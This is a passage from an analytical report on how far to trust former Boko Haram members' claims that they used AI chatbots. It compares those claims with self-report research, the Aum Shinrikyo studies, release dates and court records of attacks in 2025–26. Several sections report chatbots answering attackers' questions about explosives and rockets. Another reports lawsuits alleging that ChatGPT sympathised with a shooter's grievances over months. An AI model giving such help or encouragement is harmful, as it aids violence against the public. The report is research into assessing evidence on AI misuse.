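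The men were franker about sensitive behaviour than about everyday purchases. One possible reason is that the untreated men, who had received nothing, hoped to get help later and wanted to look poor. The men may also have forgotten small purchases, but that wouldn't easily explain why the untreated men under-reported more. If the first explanation is right, researchers should worry less about whether a topic is shameful and more about what people think they could gain from their answers.

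The Liberian method has limits. The check was a conversation, so a man who lied to the survey team and kept lying for several more days would have passed. The main result is about men hiding things they had done, whereas a former fighter might exaggerate what AI did. Blattman and colleagues still give a good reason not to dismiss testimony just because it comes from people who have broken the law.

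A study with a physical check had a much worse result. *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test* compares questionnaire answers with urine tests for just over 1,000 people in the pilot phase of an Iranian health study. Of the 147 who tested positive for drugs, only 22, or 15 percent, had reported using them. Some of the others may have taken medicines that triggered the test, which would make people look less honest than they were. Admissions were usually true, since 22 of the 25 people who reported drug use tested positive, but the questionnaire missed most of the people with a positive test.

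If former fighters behave similarly, their claims to have used chatbots to improve bombs deserve more weight than any denial that they asked about mass-casualty weapons. But saying they used AI may not go against their interest the way admitting drug use does. A man who has already admitted to making bombs loses little by adding that a chatbot helped him, and his listener may pay more attention if he does.

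The Liberian experiment also suggests that if a former commander exaggerates all his group's successes equally, the improvement he describes after it adopted chatbots could still be about right. But if he exaggerates only the later successes, the whole improvement may be imaginary. An interviewer who asks about AI makes this uneven exaggeration more likely.

### What former fighters in Nigeria can gain or lose

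A former member of Boko Haram may have spent months or years in a surrender programme before a researcher meets him. *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin*, by Berks, Breitung and colleagues, describes these programmes using 316 interviews and a survey of 4,575 people, conducted in border areas of Nigeria, Cameroon and Chad in 2023.

Nigeria's military leads Operation Safe Corridor, which began taking in former members in 2016 at a centre in Gombe State. It accepts men who have surrendered voluntarily and whom officials consider "low risk". They are supposed to spend 6 to 12 months in rehabilitation, though many have stayed far longer, and then get limited help returning to a community. By February 2025, just over 2,000 people had reportedly gone through it.

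To decide who is low risk, investigators talk to residents and vigilantes from the man's home area. Some of the people Berks and colleagues interviewed doubted that this process was accountable, and neighbours may hold old grudges. Officials distinguish a "former associate" of the group, who can enter rehabilitation, from an "ex-combatant", a label that implies an active role and can lead to prosecution. Screening in neighbouring Niger is similarly detailed and covers whether people joined voluntarily and whether they carried weapons.

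Someone in this position has a strong reason to say that he only cooked or carried water, and to repeat this to a researcher. If he typed questions into a chatbot, he may say that "they" did it. Recruiting interviewees through Operation Safe Corridor could also miss the people who know most about AI, because officials would be unlikely to class the bomb-makers and engineers on the AI teams as low risk.

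Borno state has a separate system, the Borno Model, for the much larger number of people who have come out since 2021. It had reportedly dealt with more than 93,000 people by early 2023. Most were said to be farmers from areas the insurgents controlled, so the total doesn't show how many fighters surrendered. Berks and colleagues write that the number of people made proper screening largely impossible. A researcher therefore can't assume that someone who went through the Borno Model was ever a fighter, let alone a commander.

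People can also go through more than one programme, because the countries around Lake Chad don't coordinate closely. Some people in the study had taken part in three. By then they would have told their story to several sets of officials and learned which parts officials responded well to. After that much practice, they could easily repeat the same story in a researcher's second interview, whether or not it was true.

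People who leave an armed group may not cut their ties to it. Berks and colleagues found that Boko Haram uses some former associates to gather intelligence and that others rejoin, partly because the programmes don't provide the living they expected. Someone still in touch with his old comrades may hide methods they are using or exaggerate their abilities to frighten people.

If some of Juelich's interviewees came through these programmes, they would have faced the same pressures. Her years of building trust should have reduced their fear, and their descriptions of bombings and other attacks suggest that fear didn't keep them from talking. But trust helps less when someone has repeated a story so often that he now believes it.

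### The argument over Boko Haram's foreign ties

Juelich's interviewees said that outsiders, probably linked to the Islamic State, had taught the group to use chatbots. Scholars had already argued bitterly over how much foreigners helped Boko Haram in its early years.

In December 2017 the analyst Jacob Zenn argued that al-Qaida and its allies had significantly affected three phases of Boko Haram's history: its founding in 2002 and 2003, the start of its insurgency in 2009 and 2010, and its first suicide bombings in 2011 and 2012. Five specialists responded in *A Response to Jacob Zenn on Boko Haram and al-Qa‘ida* (Higazi, Kendhammer and colleagues, 2018). They accused Zenn of relying on anonymous quotations from intelligence services, choosing convenient passages from jihadist documents and filling the gaps with speculation. They also pointed out that Nigeria's intelligence services had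 an interest in presenting Boko Haram as a global threat.

One of their examples is a January 2017 article in an al-Qaida-linked magazine. Zenn had cited it as saying that al-Qaida members in Arabia funded Muhammad Ali, whom he considers the group's founder. In the full passage, the writer connects the money with Ali's predecessor and complains that it ended up with the jihadists' opponents. The writer was also working more than a decade after the events, and during a power struggle in which the magazine's backers had taken sides. Documents from inside a jihadist movement can therefore be as self-serving as defector testimony.

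Testimony also supported the critics. One of them, Marc-Antoine Pérouse de Montclos, interviewed more than sixty suspected Boko Haram members between 2010 and 2017. None mentioned al-Qaida or any other foreign group as a reason for joining. This is good evidence about why people joined, but weak evidence about whether the group had foreign help. A man who joined because soldiers had killed his brother might not know who had trained his commander or paid for his rifle.

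In *The Folly of Crowds*, Zenn (2018) replied that his critics had misread him and that he had never claimed al-Qaida explained everything about Boko Haram. He also accused the critics of groupthink. The exchange became personal on both sides, and the editors of the journal that published the critique acknowledged that the critique contained allegations about Zenn himself.

The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggested. Higazi and colleagues accepted that al-Qaida's North African branch had given Boko Haram some training after 2009 and might have sent it 200,000 euros, but they disputed how much difference this had made. They saw no hard evidence linking the money or training to Boko Haram's attack on a prison in 2010, and noted that its leader, Abubakar Shekau, had ignored the North Africans' advice not to declare a jihad.

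Zenn compared Boko Haram with the Islamic Movement in Nigeria, a Shia group, to show that foreign help made a difference. Security forces killed about 800 of Boko Haram's followers in 2009 and 300 to 400 of the Shia group's in 2015, but only Boko Haram launched an insurgency. Zenn concluded that a crackdown doesn't start an insurgency without other factors, such as training, arms and ideology. That is sensible, but the two groups differed in ideology as well as in foreign support, so the comparison can't show how much foreign support contributed.

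The same problem arises with the AI trainers. It is plausible that the Islamic State sent instructors to ISWAP, and a commander who attended the training can say more about it than a recruit could about al-Qaida's money. But even proof that the instructors came wouldn't show how much difference they made.

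## Checking former members against other evidence: Aum Shinrikyo

A study of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the closest precedent for judging a violent group's technical ability from interviews with its former members. The researchers could compare what former members told them with trial records, police findings and one surviving laboratory sample. In Curveball's case, investigators checked his story against travel records only after the war had started.

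Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 and killed 13 people. It had also spent years trying to make biological weapons. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned the key members about those weapons in detail. The Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical attacks because those had caused casualties. Bleek worked on the early stages of the study that filled this gap, so he isn't a fully independent reviewer of it.

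### Whom the researchers interviewed

In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues list 25 interviews, all held in Tokyo between 2008 and 2012. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the work. Twenty interviews were with two prisoners on death row: Tomomasa Nakagawa, who had been the personal doctor of the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, and Masami Tsuchiya, the sect's most skilled chemist. The team also met a third prisoner, two former leaders who were free, and one unnamed member. They also list 31 letters and other communications, 22 of them from Nakagawa.

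Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the team couldn't record them. Only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. The biggest gap was the lack of an interview with Seiichi Endo, who had run the biological programme and refused to talk. Much of the study's account of that programme therefore comes from Nakagawa, who assisted Endo and heard about his work but didn't direct it. He was in much the same position as a Boko Haram commander describing what the AI team did.

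The prisoners had a reason to say they had only followed orders. Danzig and colleagues point out that they interviewed the men long after their convictions and that the men often accepted responsibility for their actions. That makes lying to escape blame less likely, although those awaiting execution may still have cared how people would remember them.

### Where the accounts conflicted

Some of the contradictions came from a single witness. In March 2010 Nakagawa said one mouse had died when the sect tested its supposed botulinum toxin, and in October he said more than 100 had. He didn't think the toxin had killed them, but he recalled that Asahara took the deaths as proof of success. By 2012 he could no longer remember how many tests he had done. These interviews took place about 20 years after the tests, a much longer gap than in Juelich's study, but his count of dead mice changed within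 seven months.

Documents helped check some dates. Tsuchiya said he began studying chemical weapons after a senior member came back from Russia in June 1993. Nakagawa disagreed and cited evidence from his own trial, which showed that the sect had ordered relevant chemicals that April. Danzig and colleagues print Nakagawa's objection in a note, but in their main text they still suggest, based on the timing, that the idea came from Russia. If the work began before June, that trip can't have prompted it, though earlier contacts with Russia might have.

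The researchers left other conflicting accounts unresolved. One former leader had heard rumours that Endo obtained bacteria from South America, but Nakagawa had never heard that he succeeded. Endo refused to speak and there was no paperwork to consult, so the researchers concluded only that he may have obtained them.

Even the number of attacks depended on how one counted. In 1990 the sect sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin between 20 and 40 times. Nakagawa pointed out that this could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as none because the liquid didn't work. Danzig and colleagues adopted his rule, which counts repeated use of the same weapon from the same laboratory against the same target as one attack. Anyone counting Boko Haram's "AI-assisted attacks" would also need a rule, for example to decide whether to include an attack in which a chatbot translated a manual months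 earlier.

The team relied on a chart that Nakagawa drew and later revised for its list of biological attacks, judging it the best available source. They also let him comment on drafts of the report, which allowed him to correct mistakes but gave the main witness some influence over their account.

They were less careful with his production figures. They calculated from his memory of the tank sizes and the number of batches that the sect had made about 450 tonnes of liquid in 1990, and they treated the result as support for members' memories of enormous quantities. But the calculation used those same memories, so it couldn't confirm them. Bleek notes that the liquid would have filled dozens of large trucks and suggests taking the recollections "with a grain of salt."

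The most serious error was about sarin production, one of the group's main capabilities. When the first edition came out in July 2011, after 20 of the interviews, the researchers believed that the sect's factory-scale methods had produced a small amount. After interviewing and writing to the same people again, they concluded that the factory had never produced any and that all the sarin came from laboratory work.

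### The sample from Kameido

On 1 July 1993, people living near Aum's eight-storey building in Kameido, Tokyo, made 118 complaints about a foul smell. A mist was coming from the roof and leaving an oily fluid on the walls. Local officials collected some of the fluid and refrigerated it, but nobody tested it for bacteria. After the subway attack, members testified that they had been spraying anthrax bacteria, hoping to start an epidemic.

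One tube of the fluid, holding 2.6 millilitres, still existed in 1999. Paul Keim and colleagues published an analysis of it in 2001, and *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) gives a fuller account. The laboratory grew bacteria from the fluid and examined 48 colonies. All were anthrax bacteria with the same genetic profile as a strain used in Japan to vaccinate animals. The strain can't form the protective capsule that makes anthrax dangerous, so it is generally harmless to people with healthy immune systems. The fluid also contained far too few spores for an effective weapon.

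Takahashi and colleagues also looked for victims by telephoning doctors at 39 medical facilities serving the area with the most complaints, where about 7,000 people lived. None of the doctors reported a case of anthrax or an unexplained illness resembling it. This evidence is weaker than the bacterial evidence because the doctors were trying to remember patients from six years earlier, but the two are consistent.

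The members had told the truth about what they sprayed. Takahashi and colleagues found the match consistent with testimony about where the strain came from. Nakagawa and another former leader, Kiyohide Hayakawa, separately told Danzig's team that they began to doubt the material after they accidentally breathed some in and stayed well.

The sample also contradicted the group's beliefs about its ability. Two interviewees said members knew they had a vaccine strain but believed Endo had made it deadly through "genetic engineering". The bacteria in the tube were still harmless, so he had failed, at least with that batch. Endo blamed the sprayer for killing the bacteria, but the laboratory grew live bacteria from fluid that had been through it. Even a working sprayer wouldn't have made a vaccine strain dangerous.

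A researcher with only the interviews could have accurately reported that senior members believed they had a deadly weapon, but many of those members had no way to know they were wrong. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Aum's leaders often exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. A Boko Haram AI team whose laptops and status depended on good results would have a similar reason to exaggerate, and a commander who believed the team's claims would repeat them in good faith.

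The tube is limited evidence because it came from one release, and the sect made several others that summer. It also doesn't explain why the sect used a vaccine strain. Other analysts have suggested a clerical mistake, a rehearsal or sabotage. Danzig and colleagues think Endo was trying to convert the strain, a theory that Bleek calls "plausible, if still speculative". Genetic work done for them in 2010 showed that the bacteria closely resembled a strain available at Endo's old university. They treat this as suggestive only, because other institutions could have had the same strain.

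### The sheep in Western Australia

Physical evidence can be ambiguous too. Aum bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, and the Australian Federal Police later concluded that the sect had tested a nerve agent on sheep there. They had found 29 dead sheep, a Japanese document with symbols for dead and injured sheep, and soil traces of a chemical that sarin breaks down into.

Nakagawa dismissed the story as an internet rumour, and Tsuchiya said he had never heard of it. Danzig and colleagues asked a chemist, Peter Haaland, to review the material they could obtain. He was unconvinced because nobody had reported testing whether decaying sheep might produce the same chemical, or one that the equipment could not distinguish from it. Some of the sheep had also died of head injuries. The researchers had no access to the original police evidence and left the question open.

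That was reasonable, because the denials were also weak evidence. The sect had a policy against animal experiments, so anyone who carried one out in Australia might have hidden it from the other members. Nakagawa's answers about animal tests also changed. In 2010 he said he knew of none besides the mice, but in 2012 he said he thought Endo had tried anthrax on cattle.

### How terrorism researchers check testimony

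Triangulation means checking a claim against a different kind of source that could have shown it to be false, so a second newspaper article about the same interview doesn't count.

Court files are useful because they list seized objects and record what witnesses said when challenged. But police and prosecutors collect what they need for a conviction. In Japan they concentrated on the sarin attacks and took less interest in how Aum worked as an organisation. According to *Anthrax revisited*, a 2023 review, police and intelligence services uncovered only a small part of the sect's programme, and only some of that evidence is public.

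An advantage of captured documents, such as accounts or letters between commanders, is that nobody wrote them for a researcher. The writers may still have been trying to impress a superior, as Aum's leaders were.

Databases such as ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) and the Global Terrorism Database list attacks by date, place and perpetrator. They rely heavily on news reports, so they miss more attacks in areas journalists can't reach. They can show whether an attack happened and roughly how many people died, but rarely how the attackers planned it.

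Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, traces weapons. Its investigators photograph weapons and bomb components that security forces have recovered, note serial numbers and other markings, and ask manufacturers and exporters who the buyers were. Its 2017 report *Weapons of the Islamic State* covered more than 40,000 items from Iraq and Syria. This work can show that two bombs contained parts from the same supplier, or that a part didn't yet exist when a witness says he used it, but it can't show who suggested the design.

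Researchers can also interview members of rival groups separately, as Juelich did with ISWAP and JAS, but this is still testimony and doesn't replace the other methods.

In 2013 Bart Schuurman and Quirine Eijkman argued that a shortage of primary sources was holding back terrorism research. Schuurman's later review, *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016*, covered 3,442 articles in nine journals and found that the use of primary data had grown considerably. But most authors still worked alone, and one person can rarely interview fighters, examine bomb parts and read court files in several languages. An article based on a single set of unchecked interviews also counts as using primary data, so the increase doesn't show that researchers check their evidence more than they used to.

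Danzig and colleagues had unusually good sources but still warn against trusting a single vantage point. They write that someone who knew only about Aum's plan to mine uranium would have thought the sect odd but basically harmless, while someone who knew only about its chemical work would have thought it formidable. Similarly, two former fighters could give honest but completely different accounts of how much AI mattered if one had used a chatbot only for engine repairs and the other only for explosives.

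### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence and police services often use a two-part scale, known as the Admiralty code, to rate a source separately from the information it provides. Sources are graded from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), with F for those whose reliability can't be judged. Information is graded from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 for information whose truth can't be judged.

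Grading the source separately from the information matters because reliable people can repeat rumours and liars sometimes tell the truth. If American analysts had graded Curveball "F3" instead of calling him "credible", policymakers could have seen that his story was rated "possibly true" (the 3) and that nobody had been able to judge his reliability (the F).

Anyone who knows Juelich's interviewees only from press accounts would have to rate each of them F ("reliability cannot be judged"). Juelich can judge their reliability better because she met many of them more than once and could see whether their stories changed. The credibility rating should vary by claim. The claims about outside trainers and dedicated AI teams deserve a 2 ("probably true") because former members of both factions described them. The claim that a chatbot's advice made a bomb more powerful deserves a 3 ("possibly true")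 at best.

The scale does not grade causation. The statement "We asked a chatbot and then the attack succeeded" could be graded 1 if logs and news reports confirmed both parts, even if the chatbot made no difference.

### Checking the chatbots against their release dates

The easiest check on the Boko Haram accounts is to compare the date a former fighter gives for using a chatbot with the company's announcement of its release. If he said he had used it before it existed, he would be wrong about the chatbot or the date.

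| Chatbot | First public release | Access in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | iPhone app from May 2023 |
| Gemini | March 2023, as Bard; renamed February 2024 | From May 2023, as Bard |
| Claude | March 2023 | Website from October 2023 |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | From April 2024 |
| Grok | November 2023, for some users of X in the US | Start date unclear |
| DeepSeek | November 2023; phone app January 2025 | No separate launch |

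All six AI tools existed by the end of 2023, so the dates don't contradict people who described the group's use of AI in 2024. The check is stricter for 2023, because nobody could have used Meta AI or Grok in the first half of that year. Someone who remembers using "Gemini" in 2023 probably used Bard and is calling it by its later name. That would be an ordinary memory slip, not a reason to distrust him.

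The dates when services became available in Nigeria are less useful than the release dates, because the factions had tools for hiding a user's location and could have used a service before it officially reached the country.

DeepSeek is the oddest name on the list. Its chatbot was little known outside China and the technology industry until January 2025, when the company's new model and phone app made headlines around the world, and most of the interviewees could speak only about earlier years. The foreign trainers may have known about it early, or the name may have come from the one person who could describe 2025. Juelich began her interviews in the summer of 2025, after the headlines, so someone may also have heard of DeepSeek in the news and later misremembered it as a tool his group had used.

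Passing this check adds little to the accounts' credibility anyway, because by 2025 anyone who followed the news could have named most of these chatbots. Press reports also differ on the list. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* names five and leaves out Meta AI. A better test would use details that outsiders were unlikely to know, such as what the screen looked like or what the free version wouldn't do at the time. The published quotations contain no such details, though Juelich's transcripts may.

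### Checking the trench attack and the drones

Nobody can yet match the motorcycle attack to an independent report, because the published accounts don't give the base or the date. ISWAP's motorcycle attacks and the army's trenches around its bases are well known, but they show only that the story is plausible.

ISWAP attacked bases in Borno many times in 2023 and 2024, so anyone who searches ACLED for the attack a former member describes will probably find one that roughly fits. The former member should name the place and the month before the search begins, so that a missing attack would count against his account. Commercial satellite images might also show whether the base had a trench at the time, and perhaps the practice trenches that the riders dug.

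Arise News attributes the story to "former Boko Haram commanders" and says the group turned to AI after a trench thwarted an assault. The plural may just be loose wording, but if a second commander described the episode independently, it would deserve more confidence than a story from Munzir alone.

A match would confirm the attack, but only chat logs or a device with the questions still on it could confirm the chatbot's part in it.

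The claim about armed drones is easier to check. Vision of Humanity reports that fighters asked how to improve explosives delivered by drone. In late December 2024, Nigerian news outlets reported that ISWAP had used drones to drop explosives on an army base at Wajiroko in Borno. This barely fits the testimony, because most of the interviewees had left by the end of that year. Those who left earlier could have known about experiments with armed drones but not about this attack. Armed groups elsewhere had been dropping explosives from drones for years, so the timing isn't evidence that the idea came from a chatbot.

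Databases are little help in checking the former fighter's claim that his group learned to send 20 men instead of 200. They rarely give a dependable number of attackers, and armies tend to exaggerate how many they killed.

### Checking the explosives

The claim that AI "made the explosion heavier" needs physical evidence. Bomb-disposal teams would have to compare devices recovered before and after the group began using chatbots, knowing the date, place and responsible faction for each. No public collection of this kind exists for JAS or ISWAP. The Nigerian military may have one, and weapons tracers could help date the components.

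Casualty figures are a poor substitute. A small bomb in a crowded market can kill more people than a large one on an empty road, so deaths per attack could rise even if the bombs stayed the same.

Recovered devices would at least show whether and when the bombs had changed. If they hadn't, that would cast serious doubt on the former commander's claim, as the Kameido sample did on Endo's. If they had improved, investigators would still have to find out why. They could check whether the design changed suddenly or gradually, and whether other branches of the Islamic State had already made the same change. A design that another branch was using before 2023 probably reached Nigeria through people rather than AI.

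## Chat logs and court records from attacks in 2025 and 2026

A chat log records what a person asked and what the chatbot answered, so nobody has to rely on memories of conversations from two years earlier. No log from Boko Haram's AI teams is public, but police, prosecutors and litigants have described the chatbot records of several people who carried out or helped plan attacks elsewhere. In some of these cases, they also described what the person already knew how to do.

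### Las Vegas, January 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret who had served twice in Afghanistan, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck blew up. Seven people had minor injuries. Six days later police announced that he had used ChatGPT. *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that he asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. ABC News (2025) adds that he asked what would set off certain explosives.

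The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called AI a "game changer" and believed this was the first case in the US in which it had helped a suspect build a device. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had supplied only information that was already public (Catalini, 2025, *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*). Both could be right, since a chatbot can save someone time by collecting public information. Neither statement gives an estimate of p0, here the chance that Livelsberger would have managed without ChatGPT.

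Livelsberger's training probably made p0 high, and the bomb gives little reason to think that ChatGPT raised his chances much. Kenny Cooper, a federal explosives official, told reporters before the police announcement that its sophistication was "not what we would expect" from someone with Livelsberger's military experience, according to Fortune (2025). McMahill thought that Livelsberger had probably planned a more damaging attack, but that the bomb was crude and the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the blast. The bomb might have been even cruder without ChatGPT, but nobody can ask him. He left notes about the country's troubles and the comrades he had lost, which explain far more about his motives than the ChatGPT questions that police described.

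### Palm Springs, May 2025

Guy Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. He killed himself, injured other people and destroyed the clinic's building. The best public account of his chatbot use is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which summarises an affidavit against Daniel Park, who was accused of supplying Bartkus with an explosive precursor.

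According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Bartkus used an AI chatbot in January to look up how to cause a large explosion with that chemical. Three days later, Park came to stay with him for two weeks. During the visit, they spent time in a garage "running experiments", according to the affidavit. Park had already shipped about 180 pounds of the chemical and later paid for another 90.

Bartkus had a chatbot, a partner with materials and somewhere to practise, and almost four months passed between the January questions and the attack. Park had begun buying the chemical in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). An FBI official also described a recipe resembling the one for the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb. The men had other ways to learn, though the chatbot may still have helped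 by correcting a mistake or explaining something that Park didn't understand.

When they announced the charges, prosecutors didn't claim that the chatbot had been decisive. They charged Park with supplying chemicals, so they had no reason to work out how much the chatbot had contributed. Park died in custody in June 2025, before a trial could test the allegations.

### The Red Fort explosion and its 2026 chargesheet

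An Indian case is closer to what the former Boko Haram members described, because it involves an organised cell with its own technician. A car exploded near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, and India's National Investigation Agency has since filed a 7,500-page chargesheet setting out its accusations. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarises a newspaper report about the chargesheet, so its account is third-hand. It puts the death toll at 11 and gives the wrong year for the attack.

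The agency accuses Jasir Bilal Wani of being the "in-house engineer" of Ansar Ghazwat-ul-Hind, an al-Qaida offshoot. He allegedly asked ChatGPT about explosive mixtures and how to build improvised rockets. He tested devices in forests and got his main explosive to work only after repeated experiments. Another member of the cell gave him two drones and told him to make them fly further and carry more.

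Small Wars Journal calls this a case in which AI-assisted weapons research "actually happened", as part of a plot that killed 11 people. But Wani's reported questions were about rockets, and the attackers used a car bomb. Even if ChatGPT taught him everything he knew about rockets, it may have contributed little or nothing to that bomb. What he learned about mixtures could have carried over, but that isn't in the summary.

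Wani later built a working device in front of the agency's bomb-disposal experts. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence of a suspect's skill, and it makes his account of his role more believable. But he had already used ChatGPT and experimented for some time, so the demonstration doesn't show what he could do before or how much he learned from each.

### An account OpenAI had already closed

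On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. The public record of her chatbot use comes largely from lawsuits against OpenAI. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) summarises these lawsuits and press reports. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that several employees recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's leaders saw no "imminent and credible" risk and only closed the account. She then opened a second account.

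OpenAI's chief executive later apologised to the community, and the company says it would now refer such an account to the police. DW reported in July that British Columbia would sue the company.

Varga describes no technical help from the chatbot. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT kept track of her grievances over months and expressed sympathy as a friend might. One complaint calls it a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally." If the plaintiffs are right, the chatbot made her more likely to attack without making her any better at it. Comparing p1 with p0 would miss that effect, because both are chances of success once someone has decided to try. The effect would show up as more attackers, which is part of what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift.

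These claims come from people seeking damages, and Varga has developed software that monitors chatbot conversations, so he has an interest in the subject too. A full log could show whether ChatGPT encouraged her, but not what she would have done without that encouragement.

### Counting the cases

Researchers have tried to count attacks like these using different rules. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) uses a database of that year's plots and attacks in which terrorists or violent extremists used AI for operational planning, excluding cases where they used it only to make propaganda. It reports a "notable rise" and describes attackers using AI to learn about explosives and security, make pictures of a planned attack, and refine their tactics in conversation.

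Three months earlier, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) had set out to explain why terrorists were adopting AI relatively slowly. Both descriptions may be accurate, because numbers can rise quickly from a low base. Chatbots were also becoming more popular with the general public. If 5 of 100 plotters used one in one year and 15 of 100 did in the next, the number of AI cases would triple without any increase in plots.

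Tech Against Terrorism uses a broader rule. Its tracker includes public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI served as an "operational assistant", so an attacker needn't belong to a group or have a political motive. By July 2026 the tracker had more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to" more than 70 deaths. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), an article on the organisation's findings, gives the Red Fort explosion as an example of AI-assisted terrorism.

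The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, reached a lower figure in October 2026. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025. Like Broekaert and Webber, it leaves out propaganda, but it covers only Europe and North America, which excludes both the Red Fort cell and Boko Haram. The difference between eleven and more than 30 therefore does not suggest that either count is wrong.

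All these researchers depend on what the authorities disclose. Security agencies often don't release details of how an attacker used AI, as DW points out, so the counts probably miss cases. After the Las Vegas attack, police forces also had a new reason to look for chatbot records. If more of them did, known cases would have gone up even without a change in how often attackers used chatbots.

The figure of 70 deaths measures how bad the attacks were, not how much AI contributed to them. The Red Fort and Tumbler Ridge attacks killed 19 people, more than a quarter of the total, and the public record doesn't show that a chatbot made either attack possible.

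To get from attacks in which AI was used to attacks in which it was needed, researchers could borrow a formula from epidemiology, the attributable fraction:

(p1 − p0) / p1.

Suppose 100 plotters use chatbots and 25 succeed, but 20 would have succeeded without them. An incident count would list 25 successful attacks involving AI, although only 5 needed it, assuming that chatbots never ruined an attack that would otherwise have worked. Case files can show how many of these plotters succeeded, but not how many would have succeeded without chatbots.

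For some attacks the fraction is probably close to zero. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three classmates after using ChatGPT during six months of preparation. The chatbot may have affected his plans or his resolve, but he would have needed little help to use a knife. Rueben Dass, the terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expected many more attacks to involve AI but didn't think it would greatly increase the number of attacks.

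### What the companies have published about terrorist users

AI companies hold the original conversations, and some of them publish threat reports about accounts they have closed for misuse. The reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google issued in 2025 were mostly about state-backed hackers, covert influence campaigns and fraud. But companies choose which cases to describe, so a company may have found jihadist groups even if its report mentions none. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the attack but didn't tell the police.

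*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) reports that all three companies ban terrorist use in their policies. Heath, who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, also notes that nearly all the major AI developers or their parent companies have joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body whose members share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. The fingerprints help platforms detect re-uploaded propaganda films, but not identify bomb-makers from the questions they ask a chatbot.

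OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied finding the Boko Haram accounts when they replied to the Washington Examiner. A confirmed match would be strong evidence that the group used the tools, and the logs would show which questions its members asked. A search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence against what the interviewees said, since the factions hid their location and had help from abroad with subscriptions. The company might also have deleted the conversations before searching.

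### What logs and interviews each leave out

Logs are much better than interviews for establishing exact words and dates. The Palm Springs records date Bartkus's research to a particular week, whereas a former Boko Haram commander couldn't say whether his training was in 2023 or 2024. A log also shows whether the chatbot refused and whether its answer was good. A former fighter may never have known that an answer was wrong, especially if the group's bomb-maker quietly corrected it.

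But a chat log rarely shows what the user already knew, since an expert checking his work and a beginner can type the same question. It also may not show why the user asked or what came of the answer. A log of ISWAP's questions about the motorcycle jump might well have ended with the chatbot's instructions, and someone reading it might have concluded that the chatbot had solved the problem. The Decoder could report the deaths in training only because a former commander told Juelich what happened next.

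It can also be hard to tell whose questions a log contains. In a June 2026 analysis cited by DW, two researchers from Moonshot, an American organisation that works against online extremism, observed extremists sharing links to chatbot conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Small Wars Journal reports that Juelich's interviewees described using multiple accounts. One log might therefore mix several people's questions, and the questions about a single plan might be spread across accounts at different companies. If a group runs an open model on its own laptop, no company has a log, and investigators would have to find the laptop.

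The two kinds of evidence also come from different people. The public logs are mostly from individuals and small cells whom police identified after an attack or arrest. Varga writes that in nearly every case he examined, existing counterterrorism monitoring couldn't have detected the AI use. People who asked a chatbot for help, got a bad answer and gave up seldom appear in court files. Interviewers can reach members of an organised group that is still fighting, including those who only received the advice. They learned about Boko Haram's foreign trainers and its rules on who could use the tools, which a company could hardly have worked out from a list of users' questions.

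Police and companies also decide which parts of a log to release, and nobody has selected excerpts in order to measure uplift. McMahill wanted to alert other police forces, the prosecutors in the Palm Springs case were pursuing a supplier, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want damages. An excerpt may show a few alarming questions from a conversation in which the chatbot mostly refused or gave wrong answers.

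Someone like Wani could provide both kinds of evidence, because he is alive and investigators say they know what he asked. A researcher could ask him to describe his conversations with ChatGPT before he sees the log, then compare his account with the text. They could then go through ChatGPT's answers one at a time, and he could say which parts he already knew and what he did next. As a defendant, he would have reasons to lie, but his errors would give researchers some idea of how far to trust a former fighter in Borno who describes a conversation from two years ago without a log.

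## What interviews can and cannot say about laboratory results

A former fighter's testimony can help check the results of laboratory trials only where what he saw overlaps with what the trials measured. The trials measured how volunteers did on harmless tasks, while he saw an armed group work with bombs and captured weapons. Even if he remembers every word he typed to a chatbot, he might be unable to say whether a trial measured AI's effect correctly.

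### The studies side by side

| Evidence | Population | Task | Model date | Comparison group | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
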